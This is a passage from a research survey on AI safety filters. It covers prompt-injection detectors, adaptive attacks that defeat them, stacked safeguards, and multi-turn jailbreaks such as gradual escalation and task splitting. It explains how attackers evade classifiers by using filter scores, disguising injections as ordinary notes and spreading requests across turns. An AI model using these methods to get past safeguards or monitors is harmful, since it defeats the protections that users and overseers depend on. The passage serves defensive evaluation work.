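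The difference between those two scores shows how much a fallback reduces the harm of a false alarm. A fallback helps less when the user needs the stronger model's abilities in the field the classifier covers. A hidden intervention is worse still, because the user can't correct for it. Anthropic apologised for its handling of Fable 5's safeguards on requests about developing advanced language models, and told Fortune (2026) that it would make those safeguards visible.

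Since the launch, researchers at Amazon have reported a way around part of the cybersecurity safeguards. Anthropic responded by training a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also flags harmless coding and debugging more often.

Fable 5 launched with almost all biology queries blocked. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes how the company rewrote the constitution in August to set out permitted uses in more detail, generated new training data and retrained the classifier. Biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85%, though virology, toxicology and molecular design remained restricted. This is good evidence that developers can adjust such a filter quickly by changing its written rules. The effect on security is harder to judge, because Anthropic reports that the new classifier still generally catches harmful requests but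 gives no figures.

People doing cybersecurity work should still expect frequent fallbacks, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, which also covers the newer Fable 5.2. The classifiers read files, search results and stored memories as well as the user's messages, so a document can cause a fallback even if the user's request is harmless. Users also pay for some requests that a classifier blocks before the model writes anything.

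Anthropic also uses Fable 5 to check for misuse. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes adding a short instruction after each answer, telling the model to assess the whole conversation. This takes little extra compute because the model has already processed the text. At a 1% false positive rate, Fable 5 flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flagged, and 94% of those the classifier rated most urgent. The assessment comes too late to stop the answer it follows, but Anthropic has used it to find large-scale misuse that its other methods had missed.

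### Predicting whether an injection would work

Probes can also help against prompt injection. Qin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out in *BASIS* that models ignore many injections and carry on with their task, so a filter that rejects every text containing an injection stops a lot of work that would have gone fine. BASIS uses one probe to estimate whether a text contains an injection and another to estimate whether the model would obey it. It rejects the text only if both scores are above their thresholds.

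Both probes use attention, the internal weights that AgentWatcher also uses to find influential passages. A model has many attention heads, each with its own set of weights. For each head, BASIS computes

ρ = S_ins / (S_ins + S_data),

where S_ins is the attention on the developer's instructions and S_data is the attention on the outside text. A value near 1 means that the head attends mostly to the instructions. An injection pulls some heads towards the outside text, which lowers their ρ. Each probe takes a weighted sum of these ratios. In Qwen3-8B, a small open model, about ten heads were enough to detect an injection, while predicting obedience took 100 to 300. The ratios are available as soon as the model has read the prompt, so BASIS can decide before the model writes anything.

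Qin and colleagues tested six open models on four tasks: judging whether a text is positive or negative, translating, summarising, and answering questions about a passage. The injections told the model to output an unrelated phrase. On the first task, Qwen3-8B resisted 322 of 500 injections even with the plainest instructions, and all 500 with the two most defensive versions of the prompt. The BASIS detector rejected between 0% and 12.4% of the texts that the model would have handled correctly, depending on the prompt, while most of the other detectors rejected more than 90%. At most 3.8% of all the attacks got past BASIS and succeeded.

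The results were weaker on other tasks. In translation, BASIS needlessly rejected an average of 31% of the texts whose injections would have failed. Across all models and tasks, it missed about 7% of the injections that would have worked. The second probe accounted for most of the performance, since a single probe trained to predict obedience did almost as well as the pair. BASIS detected injections almost perfectly, but that may be partly because all the standard injections in the test ended with the same instruction.

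Qin and colleagues then gave an attacker access to the model and to the probes' scores. In the worst of four tests, the share of dangerous injections that BASIS caught fell from 94.0% to 73.3%, and 12 of 50 attacks succeeded. BASIS stopped every successful injection in the other three tests. This result suggests some caution about Anthropic's argument that a model's internal states are much harder to manipulate than its output. However, an outside attacker can't see Claude's activations or probe scores, which makes an attack harder.

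None of these tests involved an agent with tools. If BASIS lets an injection through because the model seems likely to ignore it, the text stays in the agent's prompt, and the model might obey it several steps later. BASIS could check the prompt again at every step, but the developer would have to track which parts are instructions and which are outside data throughout a long task. Qin and colleagues also haven't tested how accurate its predictions are in such tasks.

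## Whether filters hold when the attacker adapts to them

Few developers have let an attacker see their own filter's scores, as Qin and colleagues did with BASIS. Most published detection rates come from static test sets. Let c(x) be 1 if the model would obey a text x and 0 if it wouldn't. A static test then estimates

P(s(x) < τ and c(x) = 1),

where x is a random attack from the test set. An adaptive attacker only has to find one text with s(x) < τ and c(x) = 1. The average can be close to zero while many such texts exist, because a few thousand test attacks cover very little of what a person could write.

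One of the filters that Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) tested in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* blocks text to which a language model assigns low probability. With the same threshold in both tests, it stopped all 100 jailbreak prompts that ended in a fixed, machine-generated string, but none of the 100 that an automated search had assembled from fluent sentences.

### What happened with image classifiers

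Image recognition researchers learned this first. An adversarial example is an image altered, often imperceptibly, so that a classifier mislabels it. Some researchers built detectors for these images, much as others now build detectors for prompt injections. In 2017, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner bypassed ten such detection methods. Nasr and colleagues, who include Carlini, cite that work as evidence that an attacker can fool a classifier and its detector at the same time.

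*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes two earlier studies of adaptive attacks. In 2018, Anish Athalye, Carlini and Wagner showed that many image defences that had done well against fixed attacks broke once the attacks were adapted to them. In 2020, Florian Tramèr and colleagues broke thirteen defences whose developers had already run adaptive tests. An adaptive test by a filter's own developers is therefore stronger evidence than a static test, but still fairly weak.

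Text defences are harder to test than image defences. According to Nasr and colleagues, simple programs break image defences more reliably than any human could, but automated attacks on language models are slow and expensive, and human experts routinely outperform them. A text filter that survives an automated attack has therefore passed an easier test than an image detector that survives one.

### Twelve defences and four kinds of attacker

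In October 2025 Nasr and colleagues, most of whom worked at OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, published attacks on 12 defences:

- Three change the prompt, for instance by marking untrusted text or repeating the user's request after it.
- Three retrain the model on examples of attacks.
- Four are filters: Protect AI's detector, Prompt Guard, PIGuard and Model Armor, a commercial product from Google.
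- Two depend on something the attacker isn't supposed to know, such as a hidden second run of the agent.

The researchers used four kinds of attacker and chose the ones they expected to work best against each defence. The first used the model's gradients, which requires access to its internals. They tried it on only one defence. The second was a language model that they trained by reinforcement learning, rewarding it for attacks that came closer to succeeding. The third was a search program that used a language model to revise earlier attempts and could query the agent up to 800 times per scenario. The fourth was a group of more than 500 people competing for $20,000 in prizes.

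Both the search program and the people attacked the filters. The search program received the agent's output, the filter's score and the filter's decision on whether to flag the text. The people could watch the agent's reasoning and tool calls as it worked, and they learned whether each attack had succeeded, but they didn't know which model they were attacking or whether it had a defence.

The search ran on 80 combinations of a user's task and an attacker's goal from AgentDojo, and the researchers checked the successful attacks by hand. They left out CaMeL and similar designs, against which an attack was bound to fail in most of these scenarios. Their results are therefore not evidence against limiting what an agent can do.

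The original evaluations of most of the 12 defences reported attack success rates near zero. The adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12. For one retrained model, the attack success rate rose from 2% with AgentDojo's static attacks to 96% with adaptive ones.

### Results for the four filters

All columns in the table except the GPT-5 Mini one come from an agent using Gemini 2.5 Pro. The median number of queries covers only scenarios in which the search succeeded.

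| Filter | Static attack success | Adaptive attack success | Adaptive attack success, GPT-5 Mini | Median queries to first success | Tasks completed, no attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 75% | 13 | 74% |
| Prompt Guard | 26% | 94% | 75% | 21 | 72% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 81% | 30 | 39% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 56% | 22 | 59% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 49% | 46 | 39% |

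PIGuard resisted adaptive attacks best, reducing their success rate by 29 percentage points with Gemini and 26 with GPT-5 Mini. But with Gemini it also nearly halved the share of ordinary tasks completed. Nasr and colleagues doubt that PIGuard would still resist attacks if it were tuned to an acceptable false positive rate. Prompt Guard had little effect on either ordinary work or the attacker.

With GPT-5 Mini, the static attack never succeeded, with or without a filter, so that test can't show whether the filters helped. The researchers excluded some of the attacker's goals only when they tested Protect AI's filter. Its 81% attack success rate therefore covers different scenarios from the lower rate with no filter, and doesn't show that the filter helped the attacker.

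The filters did make attackers work harder, raising the median successful search from 13 queries to between 21 and 46. The benefit is small unless someone is monitoring for failed attempts, since each one gives the defender a chance to notice the attack.

In the 29 scenarios that both people and the search program attempted, which covered filters and other defences, the program succeeded in 69% and at least one person succeeded in each. This comparison favours the people, since up to several hundred of them tried each scenario while the program had a single run. Only three participants attempted all 29. The best of them succeeded in 75%, and the program did better than the other two.

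The contest also shows that a filter's effect is hard to measure from human attempts. Against an agent using Gemini 2.5 Flash, 9.3% of submissions succeeded without Prompt Guard and 23.8% succeeded with it. The people who attacked the defended version were probably more skilled, or had learned from the undefended one, since the filter is unlikely to have helped them.

### Why the missed attacks are hard to catch

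Many of the successful texts were not obviously harmful and didn't openly try to override the user's instructions. Read on their own, they could pass for ordinary notes or procedures. Nasr and colleagues argue that a filter can't flag such texts without also flagging many harmless ones. Lowering the threshold τ makes the filter harder to evade, but it also makes the filter more likely to flag a company's real notes and procedures.

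In the extreme case, the attack contains no instruction. Geng, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *PIArena*, planted false information in documents that a model used to answer questions. The model gave the attacker's answer 81% of the time both without a defence and with PIGuard, and 74% of the time with Prompt Guard. Another detector stopped nearly all of these attacks, but with it the model answered no questions correctly, even when there was no attack. A filter that looks for instructions has nothing to detect in these documents, and checking for falsehoods instead would require knowing the right answer.

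A filter has an easier job when the operator can define exactly what it must block. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine configurations against an automated attacker that changed its strategy over hundreds of rounds to make a model reveal secrets. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. Ordinary program code that checked each answer before delivery let no secret through in 15,000 attacks. This is strong evidence for checking outgoing text against known secrets, but it doesn't apply to filtering injections, because nobody can write down the forbidden text in advance.

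### How much the attacker's advantages mattered

Anyone can download Protect AI's detector, Prompt Guard and PIGuard, so an attacker who guesses which one a company uses can obtain the same scores in private, even though no company would show them to a stranger. Showing the attacker the filter's score is therefore more realistic for these filters than for Model Armor, which is proprietary.

Knowing how the defence worked helped the attacker but wasn't necessary in the one case where Nasr and colleagues varied that knowledge. The defence, MELON, runs the agent a second time without the user's request and raises an alarm if the agent makes the same tool calls again. The attacker's search succeeded 76% of the time without knowing how MELON worked and 95% of the time with full knowledge.

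A better objection is that real attackers may get fewer attempts and less feedback than the tests allow. Someone who plants text on a web page and waits for an agent to read it may never learn why an attempt failed, and would struggle to make even 46 attempts unnoticed. Nasr and colleagues deliberately ignored these limits because they wanted to know whether a defence can be broken, not how much effort it takes.

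Ma and colleagues gave their attacker much less information. It didn't know which defence the agent had or the user's exact request. It could plant a text and count how many of several user requests led the agent to follow the text's instructions. A language model then revised the text, for six rounds in total. Against an agent using GPT-4o-mini, this attacker succeeded 52.4% of the time without a defence and 28.0% with PIGuard, which had stopped every static attack. The success rate rose from 7.2% with static attacks to 15.4% against Protect AI's detector, and from 12.6% to 33.4% against DataFilter.

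These attacks worked best when the user let the text decide what the agent should do. Against PIGuard, 17.3% succeeded when the user had specified the whole task, and 54.2% succeeded when the user had asked the agent to do whatever a document said, such as everything on a to-do list. An attacker's request can look like one more item on such a list. Against Progent, which restricts tool calls instead of judging text, no more than 11% succeeded for any type of task. CaMeL was the most effective defence overall, but it also reduced task completion the most on four of the five models. These results provide some of the evidence from adaptive attacks that supporters of limiting agents had lacked.

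Geng and colleagues tested an attacker that could see the system's response, including whether the filter had blocked the text, and that used a model with only 4 billion parameters to write the attacks. The target was a small model answering questions, summarising documents and completing code on 13 datasets, rather than an agent. With Prompt Guard, two kinds of static attack succeeded 25% to 30% of the time, averaged over the datasets, and the adaptive attacks succeeded 92% of the time. With DataFilter, the averages were 22% to 37% for the static attacks and 58% for the adaptive ones.

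PIGuard appears in all three studies, so it shows how much the result depends on the test:

| Test | What the attacker saw | Model under attack | Static attack success | Adaptive attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nasr and colleagues | Output, filter's score and decision, up to 800 queries | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0% | 71% |
| Geng and colleagues | Response, including whether the filter blocked the text | Qwen3-4B | 22% to 27% | 79% |
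| Ma and colleagues | Number of successes, six rounds | GPT-4o-mini | 0% | 28.0% |
| Ma and colleagues | Number of successes, six rounds | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0% | 4.6% |

The rows differ in tasks, models and definitions of success, so they don't isolate the effect of feedback. Nasr and colleagues warn against ranking defences even within their own study, since they followed each defence's original test procedure. In all the rows, though, the static figure was a poor guide to the adaptive one. The last row is also a reason not to treat 71% as PIGuard's failure rate, since few attacks got through when the attacker was weak and the model fairly resistant.

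PIGuard's effect on normal performance varied too. In the agent tests by Ma and colleagues, PIGuard and Protect AI's detector each cut the completion rate for ordinary tasks by a quarter to a half. On Geng and colleagues' documents, PIGuard reduced average performance only from 74% to 72%, but the adaptive attacker got past it more often than in the agent tests. Some of its apparent resistance in agents may come from blocking so much text.

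*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) compares the strongest static and adaptive attacks on a range of defences. With one small model, the average success rate was 21.7% for static attacks and 41.8% for adaptive ones. But the static figure covers 420 cases, while the adaptive figure covers 40 that the researchers picked because they were vulnerable, so the choice of cases could explain part of the difference.

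Nasr and colleagues still consider filters useful against unsophisticated or opportunistic attackers. In their own static tests, PIGuard stopped AgentDojo's stock attack completely and Protect AI's detector halved its success rate with Gemini, but Prompt Guard and Model Armor made little difference.

### Adaptive attacks on models without an added filter

Some recent figures cited in this debate measure the model alone, with no added filter. In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, Franco (2026) tried to jailbreak three Anthropic models with 7,826 harmful requests. An adaptive search succeeded on 8.5% of requests with Claude Opus 4.8, 5.0% with Claude Fable 5 and 8.8% with Fable 5.1. Static disguises, such as encodings and stock role-play, succeeded in at most 0.2% of attempts on the first two models. Franco didn't test them on Fable 5.1.

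So the gap between static and adaptive attacks isn't unique to filters. These figures can't show how much a filter would add, because it may catch the same attacks that the model already resists. Attacks can also be effective without adapting. Rewording a request once to make it more persuasive, with no feedback, succeeded on 7.6% of requests with Fable 5.1, nearly as often as the full search. A low success rate for old disguises is therefore weak evidence of how well a defence will stop other attacks, even those that don't adapt to it.

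### Whether stacking filters helps

If one filter lets through a tenth of attacks, it is tempting to think that two would let through a hundredth. That holds only if they make unrelated mistakes. When two filters with miss rates p₁ and p₂ read the same attacks, the share that both miss is

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)),

where ρ is the correlation between their misses. The second filter still helps whenever it catches something the first one misses, but the benefit shrinks as ρ grows.

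Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, measured how often combined safeguards miss the same actions, using 560 agent actions that should be blocked. Two LLM judges each missed 10.5% of the actions. If their errors were independent, both would have missed 1.1%, but both missed 5.2%, which implies a correlation of about 0.43, because two judges tend to struggle with the same cases. A set of fixed rules combined with one judge missed 1.3%, close to the 1.4% that independence predicts, because the rules and the judge have different weaknesses.

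A filter's accuracy on its own was a poor guide to how much it added to a stack. Yang added rules for cloud services that cut the rule layer's misses by a fifth. When combined with any three of the four judges, the extra rules caught nothing new, because the judges had already caught each case or the rules still missed it.

All of Yang's cases were fixed in advance. An adaptive attacker searches for a text that passes both filters, so low correlation between the filters on ordinary attacks is only weak reassurance. Nasr and colleagues report that their attacks still worked when they combined several filters, though they don't give separate success rates for the combinations.

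Alotaibi and Ahmed tested a stack of seven safeguards against an attacker who knew all of them and targeted the whole stack. They used single-message jailbreaks against a small, weakly protected model from 2023. The results depended almost entirely on one safeguard, a guard model with 8 billion parameters, which let through 3% of attacks on its own. The full stack let through 2%. Without the guard model, the other six together let through 57%, compared with 65% for the best of the six alone and 74% with no safeguards. In separate tests, all six had failed on the same 47% of requests, so even an estimate based on that overlap would have been too low.

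The guard model's success also depended on the attacker. The share of requests that got through rose from 3% when a program recombined stock sentences to 19% when a language model rewrote the requests, even though the language model had about a thirtieth as many attempts.

Stacking safeguards also causes more false alarms. The seven safeguards together refused 83% of harmless requests, compared with 8% for the model alone. Some of these were requests that no safeguard refused on its own. Those refusals came from combining a safeguard that changed the prompt with one that changed how the model produced its answer.

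The same thing happens in agents. *DefenseComposer* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 65 single defences and combinations on AgentDojo. One stack of four defences marked untrusted text, cleaned tool results twice and checked proposed actions. It stopped every static attack, but the agent completed only 2 of 40 ordinary tasks, compared with 32 with no defence. In most of the failures, one defence had removed or altered something that another needed, or their combined restrictions had blocked the task. Repairing these conflicts raised the number of completed tasks to 14.

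A simpler pair of defenses marked the boundaries of outside text and restricted the available tools. With this pair, the agent completed 31 tasks, and 0.4% of static attacks got through. When Chen and colleagues tailored attacks to the stack of four and to the pair, 8% succeeded against each, so the two extra layers added no security against an attacker who knew about them. A developer who wants a second layer would probably do better to limit the agent's tools than to add another filter that reads the same text.

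### What would settle the matter

Supporters and critics of filters could agree on a test, because they mostly disagree about which attackers matter. A useful public test would state three things that most published results leave out or scatter:

1. What the attacker knew and saw. A filter may hold against somebody who learns only whether an attack worked, and fail against somebody who sees its score.
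2. How many attempts the attacker had. Success after 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 attempts would be more informative than a single rate, since a filter that only delays an attacker might still be worth having.
3. The false positive rate at the threshold used in the attack, on the kind of text the agent reads, and the share of ordinary tasks the agent still completes.

The test would also need a run of the same attack on the same model without the filter.

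Current benchmarks vary in how well they meet these conditions. *PIDS-Bench* (2026), a test for injection detectors, states that its attacker is static and gets no feedback. *BrowseSafe++* (2026) reports false positive rates and includes an adaptive test, in which a program revises each failed injection after seeing how the agent responded. AutoDojo's code is public, and Ma and colleagues state the attacker's knowledge, the number of rounds and the drop in completed tasks. However, the attacker had only six rounds, and no people took part.

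Narisetty and colleagues propose a similar protocol for defences that restrict actions, in which the attacker knows the rules and testers also count how often the agent asks the user for approval. Testing both kinds of defence with one protocol would allow a direct comparison at the same level of disruption to ordinary work.

Tests should include human attackers, because they often succeeded where the search program failed. Nasr and colleagues recommend that companies tell human testers about every defence in the system. They also recommend that academic developers try to break their own defence by hand before publishing the code and an easy way for others to attack it.

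## Whether filters can catch attacks spread over many turns

An attacker who can't get a request past a filter in one message can spread it over several. A filter that reads one message at a time may miss the attack even if it scores each message sensibly.

Suppose a filter blocks any message that scores 0.5 or more, and a user pursues a forbidden aim over four messages that score 0.3 each. All four pass. A filter with memory could add up the scores and raise an alarm when the total reaches 1. The fourth message would trigger the alarm by bringing the total to 1.2.

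Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik (2026), in *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems*, define this failure formally. Let g(t_i) be the score of turn i on its own, with threshold τ, and let G(t_i) be a score that also takes earlier turns into account, with threshold θ. An attack gets past the first kind of filter but not the second if

max g(t_i) < τ and max G(t_i) ≥ θ,

where each maximum covers all the turns in the conversation. The difficulty is finding a G that doesn't also flag harmless conversations.

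A simple sum does flag them if they last long enough. If every message in a harmless conversation scores 0.05, the total reaches 1 after 20 messages. One remedy is to subtract a small allowance k each time and never let the total fall below zero:

R_t = max(0, R_(t−1) + s_t − k).

With k = 0.1, the harmless conversation stays at zero, while the attack gains 0.2 per message and reaches 0.8 after four. The threshold would have to be lower than before to catch it, and an attack whose messages score no more than 0.1 would never accumulate a total. PRISM's risk entries expire for much the same reason, and its author acknowledges that this makes detection depend on how slowly the attacker proceeds.

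This method, called CUSUM, works only if messages in an attack usually score above the allowance and harmless ones usually score below it. *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026) tested a CUSUM monitor on 6,000 conversations, of which 2,526 ended in a successful jailbreak. The monitor caught 12.1% of those and flagged 15.1% of the clean conversations, so it did slightly worse than random alarms. The counts imply that "clean" covers every conversation that didn't end in a jailbreak, so some of the alarms on clean conversations may have correctly flagged failed attacks, but the monitor still missed nearly nine in ten successful ones.

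*Breaking the Assumptions* explains that the individual messages looked like polite, ordinary requests. Four messages that score 0.05 each add up to only 0.2, and no threshold will separate them from normal conversation. *THRD* (2026) uses a language model to rate each message from 1 to 5 and combines the ratings over time. To improve the ratings, it instructs the model to look at the structure of a request rather than at single sensitive words. But if the messages are harmless in isolation, a filter has to keep track of their content as well as their scores.

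### Escalation, division and adjustment

In their August 2026 survey of multi-turn jailbreaks, Li and colleagues sort 45 attack methods by how the attacker organises the harmful aim. Three patterns matter most for a filter:

- In gradual escalation, the conversation starts on a harmless subject and becomes more sensitive in small steps. Earlier turns make the later requests look like a natural continuation.
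- In division of a task, the attacker splits a forbidden task into parts that look harmless separately. Either the attacker or the model then puts the answers together.
- In adjustment to the model's replies, the aim stays the same, but the attacker changes the approach after seeing how the model responded.

Li and colleagues group escalation and division together because both work through the content of the conversation, and they put adjustment in a separate category. Many attacks combine them. Crescendo (Russinovich, Salem and Eldan, 2024) escalates gradually and refers back to the model's own replies. *Defensive M2S* (Kim, 2026) quotes Crescendo's original success rates as 56% against GPT-4 and 83% against Gemini Pro.

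MHJ (Multi-turn Human Jailbreaks), also from 2024, is a dataset of 537 jailbreak conversations written by people. The models these attacks originally targeted are long out of date, but researchers still use both Crescendo and MHJ to test defences.

Gradual escalation contributes more to the success of these attacks than the number of messages does. Li and colleagues compared three ways of making the same harmful requests. Against GPT-4o, asking directly succeeded 12% of the time, repeating the request with minor rewording succeeded 18% of the time, and gradual escalation succeeded 71% of the time. The pattern was the same for three other models. A filter that counts repeated attempts would therefore target repetition, which is less dangerous than escalation.

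The order of the messages can matter too. In another experiment, the lead-up questions either became steadily more sensitive or came in random order. Against a Llama 3 model, the attack succeeded 82% of the time when the questions escalated and 48% when they were shuffled, though against a Mistral model it always succeeded in either order. A filter that only adds up the messages' scores can't account for order, because the sum is the same however the messages are arranged.

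Adjusting to the model's replies also helps the attacker. An attack with a fixed plan succeeded 54% of the time against GPT-4o, compared with 82% for a version in which several language-model agents revised the plan as they went. The second version also had more planning resources, so not all of the gain came from reading the replies.

### Filters that read the last exchange

A filter doesn't need the whole conversation if the model combines the parts of a divided task in its final answer, because the harm is visible there. Jeon, Medler and colleagues (2026), in *Do Encoders Suffice?*, tested how well small classifiers detect such harm. They compared encoders, which read a text in one pass and output a label, with decoders, the text-generating models that serve as LLM judges. The test covered about 43,000 exchanges with four recent models. The encoders read only the last question and answer.

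An encoder with 150 million parameters did worst on divided tasks, missing 50.6% of the harmful cases, compared with 30.5% for single-message attacks. A version with 400 million parameters missed 11.6% on divided tasks, its lowest miss rate for any type of attack.

A somewhat larger classifier does not clearly solve the problem. The larger encoder missed fewer attacks, but it also flagged 13.4% of all exchanges, compared with 4.8% for the smaller one, and about 70% of its alarms were false. The two were almost equally good at ranking harmful exchanges above harmless ones, so the larger one probably missed fewer attacks mainly because its threshold made it flag more. Claude, used as a judge, missed none of the divided tasks, but about four in five of its alarms across the whole test were false.

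The labels in this test are also imperfect because they describe the original request, not the model's answer. A refusal to a harmful request could count as a miss if the classifier marks the refusal as safe. If the attacker combines the parts outside the conversation, there may be no final answer that shows the harm.

### Filters that read the conversation

A filter that rereads the whole conversation after every turn needs a lot of computation. Over n turns, it processes 1 + 2 + … + n = n(n + 1)/2 turns in total, or 210 for a conversation of 20 turns, unless it can reuse earlier computation.

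Kim's Defensive M2S (multi-turn to single-turn) reduces this cost by compressing the conversation first. It drops the model's replies, puts the user's messages in a list, and trains a guard model to judge such lists. This cuts the text from about 3,200 tokens per conversation to about 170. Three guard models responded very differently on SafeDialBench, a benchmark of multi-turn jailbreaks:

| Guard model | Attacks caught, full conversation | Attacks caught, best compressed format |
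|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard | 54.9% | 93.8% |
| Nemotron | 99.0% | 87.8% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 75.1% | 24.5% |

Qwen3Guard's improvement looks fragile, since it caught 93.8% of attacks when the list had hyphens but 33.6% when it had numbers. Kim doesn't report false alarms on this benchmark, so the high figure could be partly because the model flags almost anything in that format. On a smaller set drawn from MHJ, the compressed version of Llama Guard caught 98% of 102 attacks with one false alarm in 93 harmless conversations, which makes its poor result on SafeDialBench harder to explain. Kim acknowledges that dropping the replies also removes any sign that the model has started to comply.

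G-Guard, which Huang, Huang and colleagues (2025) present in *An attention-aware GNN-based input defender against multiturn jailbreak on LLMs*, tries to keep the connections between messages. It works in four steps:

1. A program extracts the people, things and ideas that each message mentions and links them in a graph.
2. It merges this graph with the one from earlier messages, so that a new message is connected to a harmful subject that came up several turns ago.
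3. It searches a database for the most similar single question that already has a label, harmful or harmless, and adds that to the graph.
4. A graph neural network, a classifier that takes connected items as input, decides whether the newest message is harmful.

G-Guard classified 76% of messages correctly on questions built from the JailbreakBench dataset, 96% on a set that Huang and colleagues generated themselves, and 100% on questions from HarmBench. The HarmBench result means little, because accuracy and recall are identical for every defence on that set, which suggests that it had no harmless questions. If so, a filter that flags everything would also score 100%.

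The database in step 3 raised the JailbreakBench figure from 53% to 76%. But the database's harmful questions came from the same sources as the test questions, so G-Guard may do worse against new attacks. All the attacks came from one method, ActorAttack.

Mishra and colleagues instead track how far the conversation has drifted from its starting point, how much sensitive information has accumulated, and whether the model is refusing less often. A weighted sum of these signals did barely better than guessing on their paraphrased test conversations. Its AUC was about 0.60, meaning a randomly chosen attack scored higher than a randomly chosen harmless conversation about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A small neural network trained on the signals reached an AUC of about 0.92 on attacks written by people.

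Qwen3Guard, a general guard model, did even better on the same conversations when it read the full transcript, with an AUC of 0.997. Llama Guard 3 scored only 0.695. The attacks and harmless conversations came from different collections, so differences in topic or style may have made them easier to tell apart.

### When more history makes detection worse

Sheta, Deuja and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?*, adapted an existing detector called GradSafe to conversations. GradSafe uses the model's gradient, which records how each parameter would have to change to make a particular reply more likely. It pairs the user's text x with the opening of a compliant reply, computes the gradient, and compares it with the average gradient for known harmful requests:

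S(x) = cos(∇L(x), g_unsafe).

A score near 1 means the two vectors point in nearly the same direction. Sheta and colleagues scored groups of consecutive user messages this way and gave each conversation its highest group score.

With groups of three messages, the detector separated MHJ attacks from harmless synthetic conversations with an AUC of 0.98. With real conversations from WildChat, a collection of chatbot logs, the AUC fell to 0.76. At the threshold where it flagged 9% of the synthetic conversations, the detector flagged 91% of the real ones. Some WildChat conversations contained jailbreak text, but probably not enough to explain such a large difference.

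The detector worked best on single messages, where it caught about half the attacks at a 10% false positive rate. Sheta and colleagues think ordinary messages dilute the signal from the harmful ones. Dilution can't be the whole explanation, because on a second model, Qwen2.5, detection worked slightly better with the full history than with single messages, though it worked poorly with both.

Crescendo was much harder to detect. All 149 completed runs succeeded, using about three user messages on average. The detector's AUC was 0.50 for single messages, which is no better than chance, and lower for longer groups, where it usually ranked attacks as less suspicious than ordinary conversation. The harmful content appeared in the model's replies, which this detector doesn't read.

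Conf-Guard is the newest of these defences, from November 2026. Zhang, Hwang and Loaiza-Ganem (2026), in *Conf-Guard*, use existing classifiers, supplemented by a measure of how unusual each turn is compared with harmless ones. Their main contribution is a way of choosing the threshold. The defender collects n attack conversations and notes the highest risk score m_i that each reaches by the time the model produces its first harmful reply. To block a share γ of attacks, the defender picks the highest threshold λ for which at least

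(n + 1)γ

of the n attacks have m_i ≥ λ. With 60 attacks and a target of 95%, the threshold must catch at least 58 of them. The next attack will then have at least a 95% chance of being caught before the user reads a harmful reply, provided that it comes from the same source as the 60.

This guarantee doesn't cover false alarms, so a filter that stops every conversation would satisfy it. When Zhang and colleagues allowed the filter to stop 5% of harmless conversations, between 3.4% and 12.5% of automated attacks succeeded. Of MHJ's human-written attacks, 19.8% succeeded, or 47.2% when the model was instructed to comply with requests. Those figures are for filters that read the model's replies. When the filters didn't read the replies, about 60% of the human-written attacks succeeded.

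The guarantee also weakens if attackers change their methods. In a test with attack strategies missing from the calibration set, the guarantee held in most cases but not all. An attack designed by someone who has studied the filter is even less likely to resemble the attacks in that set.

Zhang and colleagues also ran Llama Guard 3 with and without the conversation history. The table compares those results with the gradient detector's. A higher AUC and a lower attack success rate are better. They measured attack success with 5% of harmless conversations stopped.

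| Detector and attacks | Measure | One turn at a time | With full history | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient detector on Llama 3.1, MHJ | AUC | 0.81 | 0.74 | Sheta and colleagues |
| Gradient detector on Llama 3.1, Crescendo | AUC | 0.50 | 0.32 | Sheta and colleagues |
| Gradient detector on Qwen2.5, MHJ | AUC | 0.56 | 0.59 | Sheta and colleagues |
| Llama Guard 3, automated attacks on Gemini | Attack success | 22.6% | 60.6% | Zhang and colleagues |
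| Llama Guard 3, MHJ | Attack success | 40.7% | 37.2% | Zhang and colleagues |

Llama Guard did worse on five of the six datasets when it was given the conversation history. Giving an existing detector more text can make it worse, perhaps because a few important sentences get lost among many ordinary ones. But Qwen3Guard did well with full transcripts, and Anthropic's exchange classifiers appear to benefit from reading answers in context. Developers should therefore test a filter both with and without the history.

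### Denying the attacker useful feedback

*D-Judge* (Gong, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tries to mislead automated attackers rather than detect their attacks. Many of these attackers use a second language model to score each reply for harmfulness, then revise their next message according to the score. D-Judge rewrites the reply before it leaves the system, keeping its meaning but making it look more harmful to the scoring model. The attacker may then stop too early or build on an approach that isn't working. A separate check compares the new version with the original and rejects the rewrite if the meaning has changed.

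Gong and colleagues ran five multi-turn attacks, including Crescendo, against GPT-4o. They counted an attack as successful if the model's original reply was harmful when the attack ended. The average attack success rate fell from 58.3% to 8.6%, while the best of the ordinary guard models reduced it only to 40.4%. Two detectors designed to track risk over a conversation did worse than all three single-turn guards in the test, with attack success rates of 50.2% and 54.2%.

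How much D-Judge helps depends on which model the attacker uses as a judge. In a test of the strongest of the five attacks with a different scoring prompt, D-Judge reduced the success rate from 51.6% to 6.4% when the judge was GPT-4o, but only from 65.2% to 34.8% when it was the newer GPT-5.4.

They also tested attackers who took some account of the defence. 17.0% of attacks succeeded whether or not the judge was warned that replies might have been rewritten. When the attacker kept going after the judge had marked the attack as successful, 30.8% succeeded. Both adaptations are modest, and neither tries to undo the rewriting. All the attackers were automated, and a person would probably be harder to mislead because the rewriting doesn't change what the replies mean. Gong and colleagues don't expect D-Judge to stop attacks prepared in advance on another model.

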